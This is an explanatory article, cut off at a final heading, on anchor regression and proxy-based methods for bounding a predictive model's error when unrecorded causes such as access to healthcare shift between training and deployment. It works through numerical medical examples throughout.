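# Robustness guarantees built from named hidden causes and limits on how they may shift

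## Why can a model fail when a cause nobody recorded changes?

Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of a predictive model's training data and the distribution of the data it is used on. It is a common reason why a model that worked in one hospital, state or year works badly in another. Some shifts have a visible source, such as an older population of patients. Others come from a hidden cause, a variable that affects the data but nobody recorded, such as access to doctors, smoking rates or the state of the local economy. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, proposed a way to prepare for changes in hidden causes. The developer names the causes that matter, states how far each might plausibly shift, and fits a model whose average error has a proven upper limit for every shift within those bounds.

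Shifts that appear to come from missing variables are common, at least in tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models in one place or period and tested them in another, using census, taxi and road-accident records. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of training and test settings. For 87.2% of those pairs, they traced more than half of the fall to a changed relation between the inputs and the outcome, and they conjecture that missing variables caused the change. They could check this in one case, where a classifier that predicted income from Californian census data lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. When they added the census field for ability to speak English, the loss was only 2.1 points. This is about as clear an example of a hidden cause as real data gives, though they present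 it as a vignette and not as a rigorous analysis.

### Access to healthcare, worked through

In a talk on their paper, Oberst and colleagues gave a medical example. A model predicts a disease from a lab result. Access to healthcare affects both the disease and the lab result, but the hospital's records do not include it. An economic shock then changes who has access.

Some notation helps here. X stands for the features, which are the model's inputs (here the lab result), Y for the outcome it predicts (severity of the disease), and A for the hidden cause. Let A measure *lack* of access, with an average of zero in the training data, so that a high A means worse than usual. People who rarely see a doctor go untreated for longer, so a high A raises both the lab reading and the severity. The simplest equations for this are

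X = A + noise in X

Y = A + noise in Y

with the two noise terms independent of each other and of A. Equations of this type make up a structural causal model: each variable is a function of its direct causes and of independent noise.

The predictor is a weight b times the lab result. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, picks the b with the smallest average squared error on the training distribution, which in this case is

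b = Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(noise in X)).

The best weight depends on the variance of the hidden cause A, although A is in neither the data nor the model. If A and both noise terms have variance 1 in the training region, the best weight b is 0.5. In a region where access is much more unequal and Var(A) is 4, the best weight is 0.8.

A high reading is largely noise where everybody has similar access to care, so it reveals little about the patient. Where access varies widely, a high reading usually means the patient has gone without care and is probably ill. The body and the laboratory work the same way in both regions, and only the mix of people differs.

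The distribution of X and Y among people with a given level of access, P(X, Y | A), is the same everywhere, but a developer without A can't observe it. They see only a mixture of these distributions, weighted by how common each level of access is. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that when the weights change, P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can all change at once.

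A hidden cause can even reverse the sign of a learned weight. Reddy and colleagues simulated several environments (groups of data, such as single hospitals or seasons, each with its own distribution) that differed in the average value of a hidden cause. Y rose with X within every environment, but a regression on X alone learned that Y falls as X rises, a case of Simpson's paradox. Three methods designed to generalise to new environments made the same error.

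### The objective

To prepare for such changes, a developer needs a way to describe data that do not exist yet. Causal models do this with an intervention, which replaces the way one variable is generated and leaves the other equations unchanged. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a well-known medical example. A model of death from pneumonia, trained on hospital patients, predicted a lower risk for people with asthma because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. Using that model to decide whom to admit amounts to an intervention on the admission policy. The biology of asthma does not change, but the model's advice becomes dangerous. In the lab-result case, the intervention replaces the training distribution of A with a different one.

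The collection of shifted distributions a developer wants to guard against is the robustness set. A model's worst-case loss is the largest average error it has on any distribution in that set. The objective is to choose the model for which this largest error is smallest. For a linear model with squared error, and with C standing for the allowed replacements ν of the hidden cause, it reads

$$\min_b \; \sup_{\nu \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_{do(A:=\nu)}\big[(Y - b^\top X)^2\big].$$

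Here do(A := ν) denotes the intervention, "sup" means the largest value over the set (or the limit the values approach), and b is a list of weights if there are several features.

In the lab-result case the average squared error has three parts:

(1 − b)² · E[A²] + b² · Var(noise in X) + Var(noise in Y).

Only the first part depends on the hidden cause, and only through E[A²], the average of its square. This average grows if access becomes more unequal or worsens for everyone. With both noise variances at 1, the errors are as follows.

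| Weight b | E[A²] = 1 (training) | E[A²] = 4 | E[A²] = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the lab result) | 2.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 (ordinary least squares) | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the robustness set contains every shift with E[A²] up to 4, the best choice is b = 0.8, with a worst-case loss of 1.80. Compared with the b that is best for the training region, its loss is 0.18 higher in that region and 0.45 lower in the worst region allowed.

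A robust weight need not estimate the effect of X on Y. In these equations the lab result has no effect on the disease, so the causal weight is b = 0, and that row is the most fragile of the four. Oberst and colleagues treat the more general case in which X also affects Y directly with strength α, while A affects X with strength β_X and Y with strength β_Y. The best weight is α if A stays fixed at zero, and it approaches α + β_Y/β_X as the variance of A grows without limit.

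### Three usual ways to choose the set

Everything now hangs on which distributions go into the set. Most earlier work chose it in one of three ways.

Distributionally robust optimisation usually considers every distribution within some statistical distance of the training data. Its appeal is that it requires no causal knowledge. However, Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) explain in *Causality-oriented robustness* that real shifts tend to run in particular directions, and a ball wide enough to include a large shift in one direction also includes equally large shifts in every other direction. In the lab-result case, suppose the variables are Gaussian and distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice. Consider the smallest ball around the training distribution of X and Y that includes the region with Var(A) = 4. For every weight b, the worst-case error over this ball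 is three times the training error. The best weight is therefore still b = 0.5, and the limit on its error is 4.5, compared with 1.80 for the set built on A.

The worst distribution in such a set can also be implausible. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe a lab-testing example in which a related approach takes the worst 20% of patients within each group. The resulting worst case is a hospital that tests all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. A smaller ball would avoid this, but someone has to choose the radius. One refinement keeps only the distributions that lie within a chosen radius of each of several source datasets. According to *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026), setting those radii takes prior knowledge that is hard to get in practice.

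Covariate shift is the assumption that the distribution of the features changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. This holds when the hidden cause acts only on X and X causes Y. It fails for the lab result, where the slope of Y on X changes from 0.5 to 0.8. Reweighting the training records to match the new region's lab results would still give a slope of 0.5. Thams and colleagues give another example where the assumption fails. A doctor's decision to order a test is itself a sign of disease, so a new testing policy changes what an order implies about the patient. A set that allows only covariate shifts can still exclude the shift that happens, however large the set is.

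Invariance is the strictest requirement. It means that a model's performance does not depend on A at all, however much A shifts. In the table, b = 1 meets this requirement, with an error of 2.00 everywhere. But its error is a third higher than that of ordinary least squares in the region where the developer has data, and b = 0.8 matches or beats it in every column. Invariance may also be impossible. If access affects the disease in some way that no feature reflects, no choice of weights will cancel that effect. Methods that look for invariant relations by comparing environments also need environments that differ in the right respects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists too few environments, and labels that do not expose the mechanism, among the reasons these methods fail.

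Restricting a model to causal features, a popular route to invariance, has not done well in practice either. Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks and found that those using all available features were more accurate than those using only causal features on every task, both in the training domain and in new ones. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that several of those causal features had an unstable relation to the outcome, so the experiments show that the theory's assumptions failed, not that the theory is wrong. That seems a fair reading, but it is little help to practitioners, who would have picked the same features for the same reasons.

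*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) had already combined two of these ideas. Its set of possible shifts contains only interventions on named variables, such as the age mix of patients, that stay within a limited distance of the training data. This excludes both shifts in arbitrary directions and shifts of unlimited size. However, the method assumes that the data include every common cause, which rules out the healthcare case.

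### Name the causes, then bound them

Oberst and colleagues keep the limited interventions but do not require the cause to have been measured. Both steps of their method draw on prior knowledge.

The developer begins by naming the causes whose variation matters. For the medical model, these might be access to primary care and housing stability. If the training data contain neither, the developer looks for proxies, which are measured variables that reflect a hidden cause with some noise, such as self-reported income or the distance to the nearest clinic.

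The next step is to define the set C of plausible shifts. If the two named causes are access and housing, C can be drawn as a region on a graph with one cause on each axis. The training data occupy an ellipse around the middle, and C is a larger ellipse. The developer can stretch C in a direction that looks risky or move it towards a change that looks likely. The mathematics extends anchor regression, an earlier method that does the same for measured causes.

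Naming a hidden cause and limiting how far it may shift is useful mainly because it gives people a question they can answer. Nobody has a feel for whether a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.45 is large, but a health economist can at least argue about whether access to a doctor could become twice as unequal within five years, using figures from other places and from past recessions.

The causal assumptions may be milder than they sound. All relations must be linear. The named causes must be anchor variables, meaning that nothing else in the model causes them, and whatever replaces them after the shift must be independent of the noise terms. The developer does not have to know how the features, the outcome and any other hidden variables affect one another.

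In the lab-result case, if the two equations hold in the new region with the same noise as before, and E[A²] there is at most 4, then the model with b = 0.8 has an average squared error of at most 1.80. This bound is proved from those conditions, which rest on what the developer knows about the domain. No amount of training data from one region can establish that they hold.

The limit applies to the average over the whole population. For people whose own A is 4, far out in the tail, the expected squared error is 2.28, even in a region that satisfies the bound. The guarantee also covers only changes in A. If the new hospital has a less precise machine, which raises the variance of the noise in the lab result from 1 to 3, the error at b = 0.8 increases to 2.96 even though access is unchanged from training.

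## How does a limit on a cause's shift become a limit on error?

The limit of 1.80 in the lab-result case came from equations known in full. A real developer doesn't know the equations or their coefficients, but can compute the same limit from the training data if someone recorded A for the training patients, perhaps through a survey of access to care. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) proves this as its central theorem. The fitted model predicts from X alone, so nobody has to record A for future patients.

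### The model and the objective

The theorem assumes that linear equations generate the data. If V is the list made up of X, Y and any other hidden variables H, the equations are

$$V = BV + MA + \varepsilon .$$

The matrix B holds the effects of X, Y and H on one another, M holds the effects of A on each of them, and ε is noise independent of A. Every variable has mean zero in the training data. A can have several components, such as access and housing, or it can mark which hospital each patient attended.

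A is an anchor variable, so nothing in the model causes it. The model otherwise allows almost any causal arrangement, including loops. Rothenhäusler and colleagues count 512 possible causal diagrams with a single X, H and A. The method does not use any entry of B or M.

Anchor regression picks the weights b that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - b^\top X)^2\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y - b^\top X \mid A]\big)^2\big].$$

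This is the usual squared error plus λ times a penalty. The inner expectation in the penalty is the model's average error among people with a given A, which is the part of the error that A predicts. If A marks hospitals, it is each hospital's average error, so a model that underestimates severity in one hospital and overestimates it in another is penalized even if the two errors cancel overall. Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty and leaves ordinary least squares.

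According to the theorem, this objective equals the worst-case loss

$$\sup_{\nu \in C(\lambda)} \mathbb{E}_{do(A:=\nu)}\big[(Y - b^\top X)^2\big], \qquad C(\lambda) = \big\{\nu : \mathbb{E}[\nu\nu^\top] \preceq (1+\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\big\},$$

where ν is independent of the noise. The symbol ⪯ compares second moments in every direction: for any weighted sum of the components of A, the average square after the shift is at most 1 + λ times what it was in training. Take a single A with variance 1, and λ = 3. The set then contains every ν whose average square is at most 4. Access could become twice as spread out around the same average, or worsen by 2 units for everyone, or worsen by 1 unit on average with a variance of 3.

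### Why the two are equal

The proof is short, and it shows where each assumption is needed.

1. *Solve the equations.* Because they are linear, X and Y are both weighted sums of A and the noise terms. So the model's error is one too: Y − bᵀX = cᵀA + u. Here u is a mixture of noise terms, and c is how far the error moves when A moves by one unit. Both depend on b.
2. *Intervene.* Replacing A with ν leaves B, M and the noise alone. The error becomes cᵀν + u, with the same c and the same u.
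3. *Square and average.* The result is E[(cᵀν)²] + E[u²]. The cross term is zero because ν is independent of the noise, which averages zero.
4. *Find the worst shift.* By the definition of C(λ), E[(cᵀν)²] is at most (1 + λ)E[(cᵀA)²]. A shift that stretches the training distribution of A by a factor of √(1 + λ) reaches this maximum. The worst-case loss is therefore E[u²] + (1 + λ)E[(cᵀA)²].
5. *Go back to the training data.* There, A is independent of u, so the part of the error that A predicts is exactly cᵀA. The ordinary training error is E[u²] + E[(cᵀA)²]. Adding λE[(cᵀA)²] to it gives the worst-case loss from step 4, and this sum is the objective.

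So the developer never has to work out c or u. Both parts of the objective are averages over training records.

The result is an equality that holds for every b, not only the best one. So a developer who fitted a linear model by another method can put its weights into the formula and calculate the model's worst-case loss.

Linearity matters in steps 1 and 4. If the error also depended on the square of A, the average squared error would involve the fourth power of ν, which a limit on the second moment does not limit.

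The other requirement, that nothing in the model causes A, is easier to break without noticing. Suppose a health authority opens clinics where the underlying need H is greatest, so that A, the lack of access, is exactly −H. Let severity be Y = A + H + noise, where H and the noise each have variance 1. In the training data, A and H cancel out, so Y is pure noise. For a model that ignores the lab result, A predicts none of the error, and the objective is 1 for every λ. Then a recession closes clinics without regard to need, and E[A²] rises to 4. The model's average squared error is now 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, although the formula gave a limit of 1. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, name linearity and the exogeneity of A (nothing in the model causes it) as the two crucial assumptions.

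A and the noise, by contrast, need not be independent. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, proves the same equality when the two are only uncorrelated, which allows some hospitals to have noisier data than others. But the guarantee then uses the average noise across the training data, so it does not bound the error in a hospital whose data is noisier than average.

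To fit the model, the developer regresses X and Y on A, multiplies the predicted parts by √(1 + λ), adds back the unchanged remainders, and runs ordinary least squares on the result. With λ = 3 and hospitals as A, this doubles the differences between the hospitals' averages. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the procedure as generating artificially perturbed data and then fitting a standard model to them.

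The theorem is about true averages, which a sample only estimates. Each hospital's average error includes some chance variation, which inflates the penalty. Londschien calculates that when every environment has n records, this variation caps the effective value of 1 + λ at about n, whatever λ the developer enters. With ten patients per hospital, setting λ = 100 gives much less protection than it appears to.

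### The price of protection

In the lab-result case, X = A + noise and Y = A + noise, with all variances equal to 1. The model's error is

Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (noise in Y) − b · (noise in X).

So c is 1 − b, E[u²] is 1 + b², and the objective is

1 + b² + (1 + λ)(1 − b)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = (1 + λ)/(2 + λ). The table shows how much each of the two sources contributes to the error for four such weights.

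| λ | Weight b | Error from noise | Error from A in training | Total with no shift | Total when E[A²] = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary least squares) | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.16 | 1.52 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.64 | 0.04 | 1.68 | 1.80 |
| Unlimited (full invariance) | 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A larger weight on the lab result cancels more of the effect of A, because the lab result carries information about A, but it also adds more of the lab's noise to the prediction. If the lab result reflected access perfectly, ordinary least squares would already choose b = 1, and protection against shifts in A would not require accepting more noise.

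At λ = 3 the model's error is 12% higher than that of ordinary least squares in the training region and 20% lower when E[A²] is 4. The first part of the protection adds much less training error than the rest. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5 adds only 0.02 to the training error and already reduces the error under the shift by 0.25. Training error is flat around its minimum, so a small step away from ordinary least squares barely raises it, while the dependence on A falls immediately. The last step here, from b = 0.8 to b = 1, adds 0.32 to the training error and also raises the error when E[A²] is 4.

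Which weight gives the lowest error depends on the shift that actually happens. The weight 0.8 has lower error than ordinary least squares only if E[A²] rises above about 1.86, so access has to become nearly twice as variable (or shift by an equivalent amount). The fully invariant weight has lower error than ordinary least squares when E[A²] exceeds 3, and lower error than 0.8 only when E[A²] exceeds 9.

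In this example, full invariance is never the best choice when the shift is limited. If the developer is sure that E[A²] will stay below some number m, the best weight is m/(m + 1), and its worst-case loss is 1 + m/(m + 1). For every finite m, this loss is below 2, which is the loss of the fully invariant weight.

The formula also covers the case where access becomes more equal, for which λ should be negative. At λ = −1, the lowest value allowed, the developer assumes that A will stop varying. The best weight is then b = 0, which gives an error of 1.00 in a region where everyone has the same access, compared with 1.25 for ordinary least squares. Statisticians call setting λ = −1 partialling out A, or adjusting for it.

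These numbers can also be interpreted without a causal model. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that if X, Y and A are jointly Gaussian, the objective is also a quantile of the model's average squared error among people with the same A. For λ = 3, it is roughly the 95th percentile. In the lab-result case, about 95% of the training patients have a level of access at which the weight 0.8 has an average squared error of at most 1.80. This describes the training population, so it holds even if the causal assumptions are wrong, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on error in a new region.

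With several components of A, the same λ has to serve for all of them, which can make the method more conservative than necessary. Londschien gives an example with two directions of shift. Nine-tenths of the training data come from environments shifted by 1 unit in the first direction, and the remaining tenth from environments shifted by 3 units in the second. The average squared shift is 0.9 in both directions, so the penalty weights them equally. Protecting against the rare 3-unit shift requires λ = 9, which also protects against 3-unit shifts in the first direction, where no training shift exceeded 1 unit.

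Londschien's alternative replaces the average of the squared environment errors with an average over the worst fraction of environments, called conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance. With that fraction set to a tenth, the robustness set includes the rare shift even at λ = 0. But the estimates rest on fewer environments and vary more from sample to sample. If the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian, the ordinary penalty is the better choice because it gives the same result with less variation.

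### Instrumental variables and K-class estimators

Economists have long used a variable like A for another purpose, to estimate the effect of X on Y when a hidden variable influences both. A must then be an instrument, meaning that it affects X, has no route to Y except through X, and is unrelated to the hidden variables. If A meets these conditions, the causal weights leave an error that A can't predict. Two-stage least squares, the standard method, looks for such weights by minimising the anchor penalty and ignoring the ordinary squared error. As λ grows, anchor regression approaches two-stage least squares.

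Anchor regression drops the requirement that A affect Y only through X. In the proof, a direct effect of A on Y becomes part of c, and the other steps are unchanged. This helps in medical uses, where access to care affects disease by routes other than a lab result. Without the requirement, however, the developer can no longer interpret the weights causally.

Even a valid instrument does not make the causal weight the best predictor. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, A is +1 or −1, a hidden H affects both X and Y, and the true effect of X on Y is 1:

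X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

Ordinary least squares gives a weight of 1.67, because X also carries information about H. Suppose an intervention sets A to 1.8 for everyone. From these equations, the average squared error is then 5.00 for the causal weight, 4.66 for ordinary least squares and 4.29 for anchor regression with λ = 4. The causal weight's error stays at 5.00 however far A moves, but it is lower than anchor regression's only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. The set of shifts for λ = 4 extends to about 2.2.

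Causal weights can also fail when the shift acts on a hidden variable instead of on X. Rothenhäusler and colleagues ran a second comparison in which A acts on the hidden variable H. They gave one method the true effect of X on Y, and it did worse than both ordinary least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift. Using the true effect protects against interventions on X, but this comparison had none.

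When there are several features, full invariance may not recover their causal effects. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example with two features, whose true effects are 1 and 0, and an anchor that imposes only one restriction on the two weights, so many pairs of weights satisfy it. As λ grows, anchor regression converges to a pair other than the causal one. This matters more for estimating effects than for prediction, because every pair that satisfies the restriction has an error that does not change with A.

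If A has more components than there are features, there may be no weights that remove the dependence on A. In that case, the worst-case loss grows without limit as λ grows. A developer who has recorded A can test for this by checking whether any weights bring the penalty to zero in the training data.

It can also be clear from the data that there is no trade-off to make. If the weights at λ = −1 equal those in the limit of large λ, then all the weights in between are the same too. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this property anchor stability. If some weights also bring the penalty to zero, the model's average error is the same after any shift in A, and ordinary least squares already gives as much protection as the method can. Under further conditions, including that some component of A acts on every feature, the weights also equal the causal effects. The lab-result case is far from stable,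 because its weight runs from 0 to 1.

Jakobsen and Peters connect all this to a family of estimators that econometricians have used since the 1950s. K-class estimators have a parameter κ, which gives ordinary least squares at κ = 0 and two-stage least squares at κ = 1. When none of the anchors is used as a feature, the K-class estimator with parameter κ is identical to anchor regression with

κ = λ/(1 + λ).

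So λ = 3 corresponds to κ = 0.75. Econometricians judge these estimators by how well they recover causal effects. A fixed κ below 1 is hard to defend by that standard, because the estimate may not approach the true effect even with unlimited data. Jakobsen and Peters justify it differently: for any fixed κ with 0 ≤ κ < 1, the estimator approaches the weights that minimize the worst-case loss over shifts whose second moment is at most 1/(1 − κ) times that of A in training. At κ = 0.75 this factor is 4, as expected.

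Unlike the original, their theorem lets some components of A serve as features. For example, a hospital that records new patients' insurance status can use it for prediction and still be protected against changes in how common each status is. The guarantee also holds despite mistakes that would invalidate a causal estimate, such as leaving a relevant variable out of the equation for Y.

The guarantee does not extend to values of κ chosen from the data, which excludes several popular estimators in the family. It also excludes PULSE, an estimator proposed by Jakobsen and Peters, which raises λ from zero until a statistical test no longer rejects the hypothesis that A and the model's error are uncorrelated. PULSE is designed to estimate causal effects, and in simulations it did better than two-stage least squares in several settings with weak instruments. A developer who wants a bound on prediction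 error has to choose λ before looking at the data, based on a judgement of how far A could plausibly shift.

### Classes, stages and censored outcomes

Squared error works well for outcomes like blood pressure but poorly for a diagnosis, a disease stage from 1 to 4, or survival times when some are censored. A survival time is censored if the patient was still alive at the end of the study, so the records show only that it exceeds some value. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) extends the method to ordered and censored outcomes with models that predict a whole distribution for Y.

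The negative log-likelihood replaces the squared error in the objective, and a score residual replaces the ordinary residual in the penalty. The negative log-likelihood is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. The score residual is the rate at which an observation's log-likelihood would change if the model's prediction moved slightly, so it has a sign and a size even where Y − bᵀX makes no sense. For a normal linear regression, the score residual is the ordinary residual on a different scale, and with constant variance the method reduces to anchor regression.

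Outside that case, the objective no longer equals the worst-case loss. The proof requires the error to be linear in A and the loss to be the squared error, so that the noise and the shift contribute separately. A log-likelihood for disease stages doesn't split in this way. Kook and colleagues prove the weaker result that, in the limit of a very large penalty, the average score residual stays the same under any intervention on A, provided that its average is linear in A during training. This means that the model will not become biased in a particular sense, but the result doesn't bound the loss, and it doesn't cover the moderate penalties that people would actually use.

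Their experiments do show the familiar trade-off. They predicted house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, leaving out one town at a time and using the towns as anchors. A mild penalty improved predictions for the three hardest-to-predict towns (Beacon Hill, Back Bay and North End) and worsened them for most of the others. The gain was slightly smaller once the model accounted for the censoring of prices above $50,000. In simulations with ordered outcomes, the penalty helped when A moved well beyond its training range, and hurt when A stayed within it and the training data already varied a lot.

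For outcomes with two classes, Londschien, Burger and colleagues combine the score-residual penalty with boosted decision trees, which build a prediction from many small trees fitted one after another (*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, 2025). They use a probit model, which turns a score into a probability through the normal distribution, because it makes the objective convex and the fitting stable, which the more common logistic model does not. Using trees also departs from the theorem, because the proof assumes that a linear relation continues outside the range of the training data, while the trees' predictions level off there. Apart from a preliminary result for full invariance, Londschien and colleagues know of no guarantee for such models, so the case for using them in intensive care has to rest on their performance in new hospitals.

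## What if the cause was not measured but has noisy proxies?

Anchor regression needs a value of A for every training patient, and hospitals usually don't have one for something like access to healthcare. They are more likely to have proxies for it, and the simplest approach is to use one in place of A. Oberst and colleagues call this proxy anchor regression. They show that it still gives a guarantee, but for a smaller set of shifts than the developer asked for, and the developer usually can't calculate how much smaller. A second proxy restores the full set if its errors are unrelated to those of the first.

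### One proxy

Take a proxy W = A + noise in W, where the noise is independent of everything else. Its reliability ratio is the share of its variance that comes from A:

ρ = Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(noise in W)).

When the developer puts W in place of A in the objective, the result is again exactly a worst-case loss. With a single hidden cause, however, the robustness set is now

$$\mathbb{E}[\nu^2] \le (1 + \lambda\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[A^2],$$

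where the theorem for a measured A had 1 + λ.

The lab-result case shows where ρ comes from. The model's error is Y − bX = (1 − b)A plus noise, so a regression of the error on A has slope 1 − b. Let the noise in W have variance 1, like everything else in the example, so that ρ = 0.5. A regression of the error on W then has slope (1 − b)/2, because half the variation in W has nothing to do with the error. The penalty is the average square of the predicted part, which is the squared slope times Var(W):

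((1 − b)/2)² · 2 = 0.5(1 − b)².

With A itself it was (1 − b)². At λ = 3 the objective is therefore

1 + b² + (1 − b)² + 3 · 0.5(1 − b)² = 1 + b² + 2.5(1 − b)².

The best weight is 2.5/3.5 = 0.714, and the computed worst-case error is 1.71, which is a correct limit for shifts with E[A²] up to 2.5. A developer who forgets about the noise will take 1.71 as the limit for shifts up to 4, where the model's error is 1.84. No weight could achieve 1.71 there, since even the best one, 0.8, has an error of 1.80. The false limit is a more serious problem than the model's slightly higher error.

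Epidemiologists call this shrinking of the slope "regression dilution". *Regression dilution bias* (Berglund, 2012) describes how random error in measuring a risk factor makes its association with a disease look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the slope by the reliability ratio.

With several hidden causes, the loss of protection can differ from one to another. The set becomes

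$$\mathbb{E}[\nu\nu^\top] \preceq \mathbb{E}[AA^\top] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[AW^\top]\,\mathbb{E}[WW^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[WA^\top].$$

Suppose access and housing stability are uncorrelated, and each has its own proxy, with reliability 0.9 for access and 0.3 for housing. At λ = 3, the guarantee covers a 3.7-fold rise in the second moment of access but only a 1.9-fold rise for housing. It therefore protects less against shifts in the cause that is measured less reliably, and the developer may want the opposite.

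As ρ approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the method becomes ordinary least squares. Noise doesn't matter if the developer wants full invariance, because the penalty is zero only at b = 1, whether it is computed from A or from W. Both versions therefore converge to b = 1 as λ grows without limit. One proxy is then enough, provided it responds to every hidden cause.

### Why the data cannot settle the ratio

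If ρ were known, we could fix this by replacing λ with λ/ρ. In the example, using λ = 6 restores the weight of 0.8 and the limit of 1.80. But ρ is generally not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited observed data wouldn't determine it.

Oberst and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in which two structural causal models give X, Y and W the same joint distribution but have different reliability ratios. In such models A affects W, X and Y, and X may also affect Y. The following pair uses numbers that fit the lab-result case, and every variable is Gaussian.

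| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of A | 1 | 1.5 |
| Proxy W | A + noise (variance 1) | A + noise (variance 0.5) |
| Lab result X | A + noise (variance 1) | ⅔A + noise (variance 4/3) |
| Severity Y | A + noise (variance 1) | ¼X + ½A + noise (variance 1.25) |
| Reliability ratio | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rise in E[A²] covered at λ = 3 | 2.5-fold | 3.25-fold |
| Best weight for a fourfold rise | 0.8 | 0.75 |

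In both models, W, X and Y each have variance 2, and each pair has covariance 1. Variances and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so no test can distinguish the two models. In both, the developer fits the same weight, 0.714, and computes the same limit, 1.71. If E[A²] then rises fourfold, the error is 1.84 in the first model and 1.76 in the second.

The models differ in how they explain the correlation between the lab result and the disease. In the first, all of it comes from access. In the second, part of it is an effect of X on Y, so A has less to explain. A developer who knew that X had no effect on Y could use the lab result as a second proxy, and calculate the ratio as

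Cov(W, X) · Cov(W, Y) / (Cov(X, Y) · Var(W)) = 1 · 1 / (1 · 2) = 0.5.

Anchor regression is attractive because it doesn't require knowledge of that kind, and with one noisy proxy the developer pays for the ignorance.

The data do set a lower bound on the ratio. The noise in W is unrelated to X and Y, so any variance in W that X and Y jointly predict must come from A. In the example, they predict one third of W's variance, and every ratio from 1/3 to 1 is compatible with the data. *Achievable distributional robustness* suggests a way to handle such a range.

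*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) proposes, for a related problem, judging a predictor by its largest worst-case loss over all the causal models that fit the training data. Here, that means assuming the lowest compatible ratio, 1/3, and entering λ = 9. The weight is then 0.846, and the predictor's error is at most 1.85 after any fourfold rise, whichever of these models is true. Knowing that the ratio is 0.5 would lower this bound only slightly, to 1.80. The difference would be larger if X and Y predicted little of W, because the lowest compatible ratio would then be close to zero.

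A hidden cause that isn't Gaussian gives the developer more to work with. Kivva, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2023), in *A Cross-Moment Approach for Causal Effect Estimation*, study the same causal diagram as the counterexample, with the aim of estimating the effect of X on Y. They prove that one proxy is enough if the hidden cause is non-Gaussian (under mild conditions on its moments), and that nothing works if the observed variables are jointly Gaussian. When A is skewed, their method uses the ratio

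E[X²W] / E[W²X].

The independent noise terms drop out of both averages, which leaves the ratio of A's effect on X to its effect on W. This ratio is 1 in the first model and 2/3 in the second. Dividing Cov(X, W) by it gives the part of Var(W) that comes from A, and hence the reliability ratio. Access to care is probably skewed, so this could work in practice. But third moments are hard to estimate, and if the skew is mild, the method divides one number near zero by another. *Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants* (2025) extends the approach to a proxy that itself influences X.

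The other way to learn the ratio is to collect more data about the proxy. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derived conditions for recovering causal effects from proxies with and without external studies of the proxy. Such studies usually measure the same people twice. Rutter, Millard and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables*, did this with data from UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 British adults. They estimated reliability from the agreement between repeated measurements and found values of 0.93 for body mass index, 0.52 for the variation in red blood cell size and 0.29 for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. The median was 0.35 for diet variables from online questionnaires and 0.85 for medical imaging. At λ = 3, a ratio of 0.29 would cut the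 covered rise from fourfold to less than twofold.

Repeat measurements can make a proxy look better than it is, though. If patients report the same income twice, the measurement is reliable, but income also varies for reasons unrelated to access to a doctor. That variation repeats too, so it counts as signal in the study. The developer needs the share of the variance that comes from access, which may be much lower than the share that repeats.

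### Assuming a ratio

A developer with only one proxy may have to guess the ratio. The next table shows the consequences of guessing in the lab-result case when the true ratio is 0.5 and the developer wants protection up to E[A²] = 4.

| Assumed ratio | λ entered | E[A²] really covered | Weight b | Computed limit | Error at E[A²] = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (noise ignored) | 3 | 2.5 | 0.714 | 1.71 | 1.84 |
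| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1/3 | 9 | 5.5 | 0.846 | 1.85 | 1.81 |

Overestimating the ratio breaks the guarantee, while underestimating it makes the model more cautious than necessary but leaves the computed limit valid. A developer therefore needs only a value that the true ratio is unlikely to fall below, not the exact ratio.

Oberst and colleagues include a wrongly assumed ratio among their synthetic experiments, and the direction is the same: too high a ratio gives too little protection, and too low a ratio gives too much. (Their main text has this backwards in one place, but the supplement has it right.)

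### Two proxies

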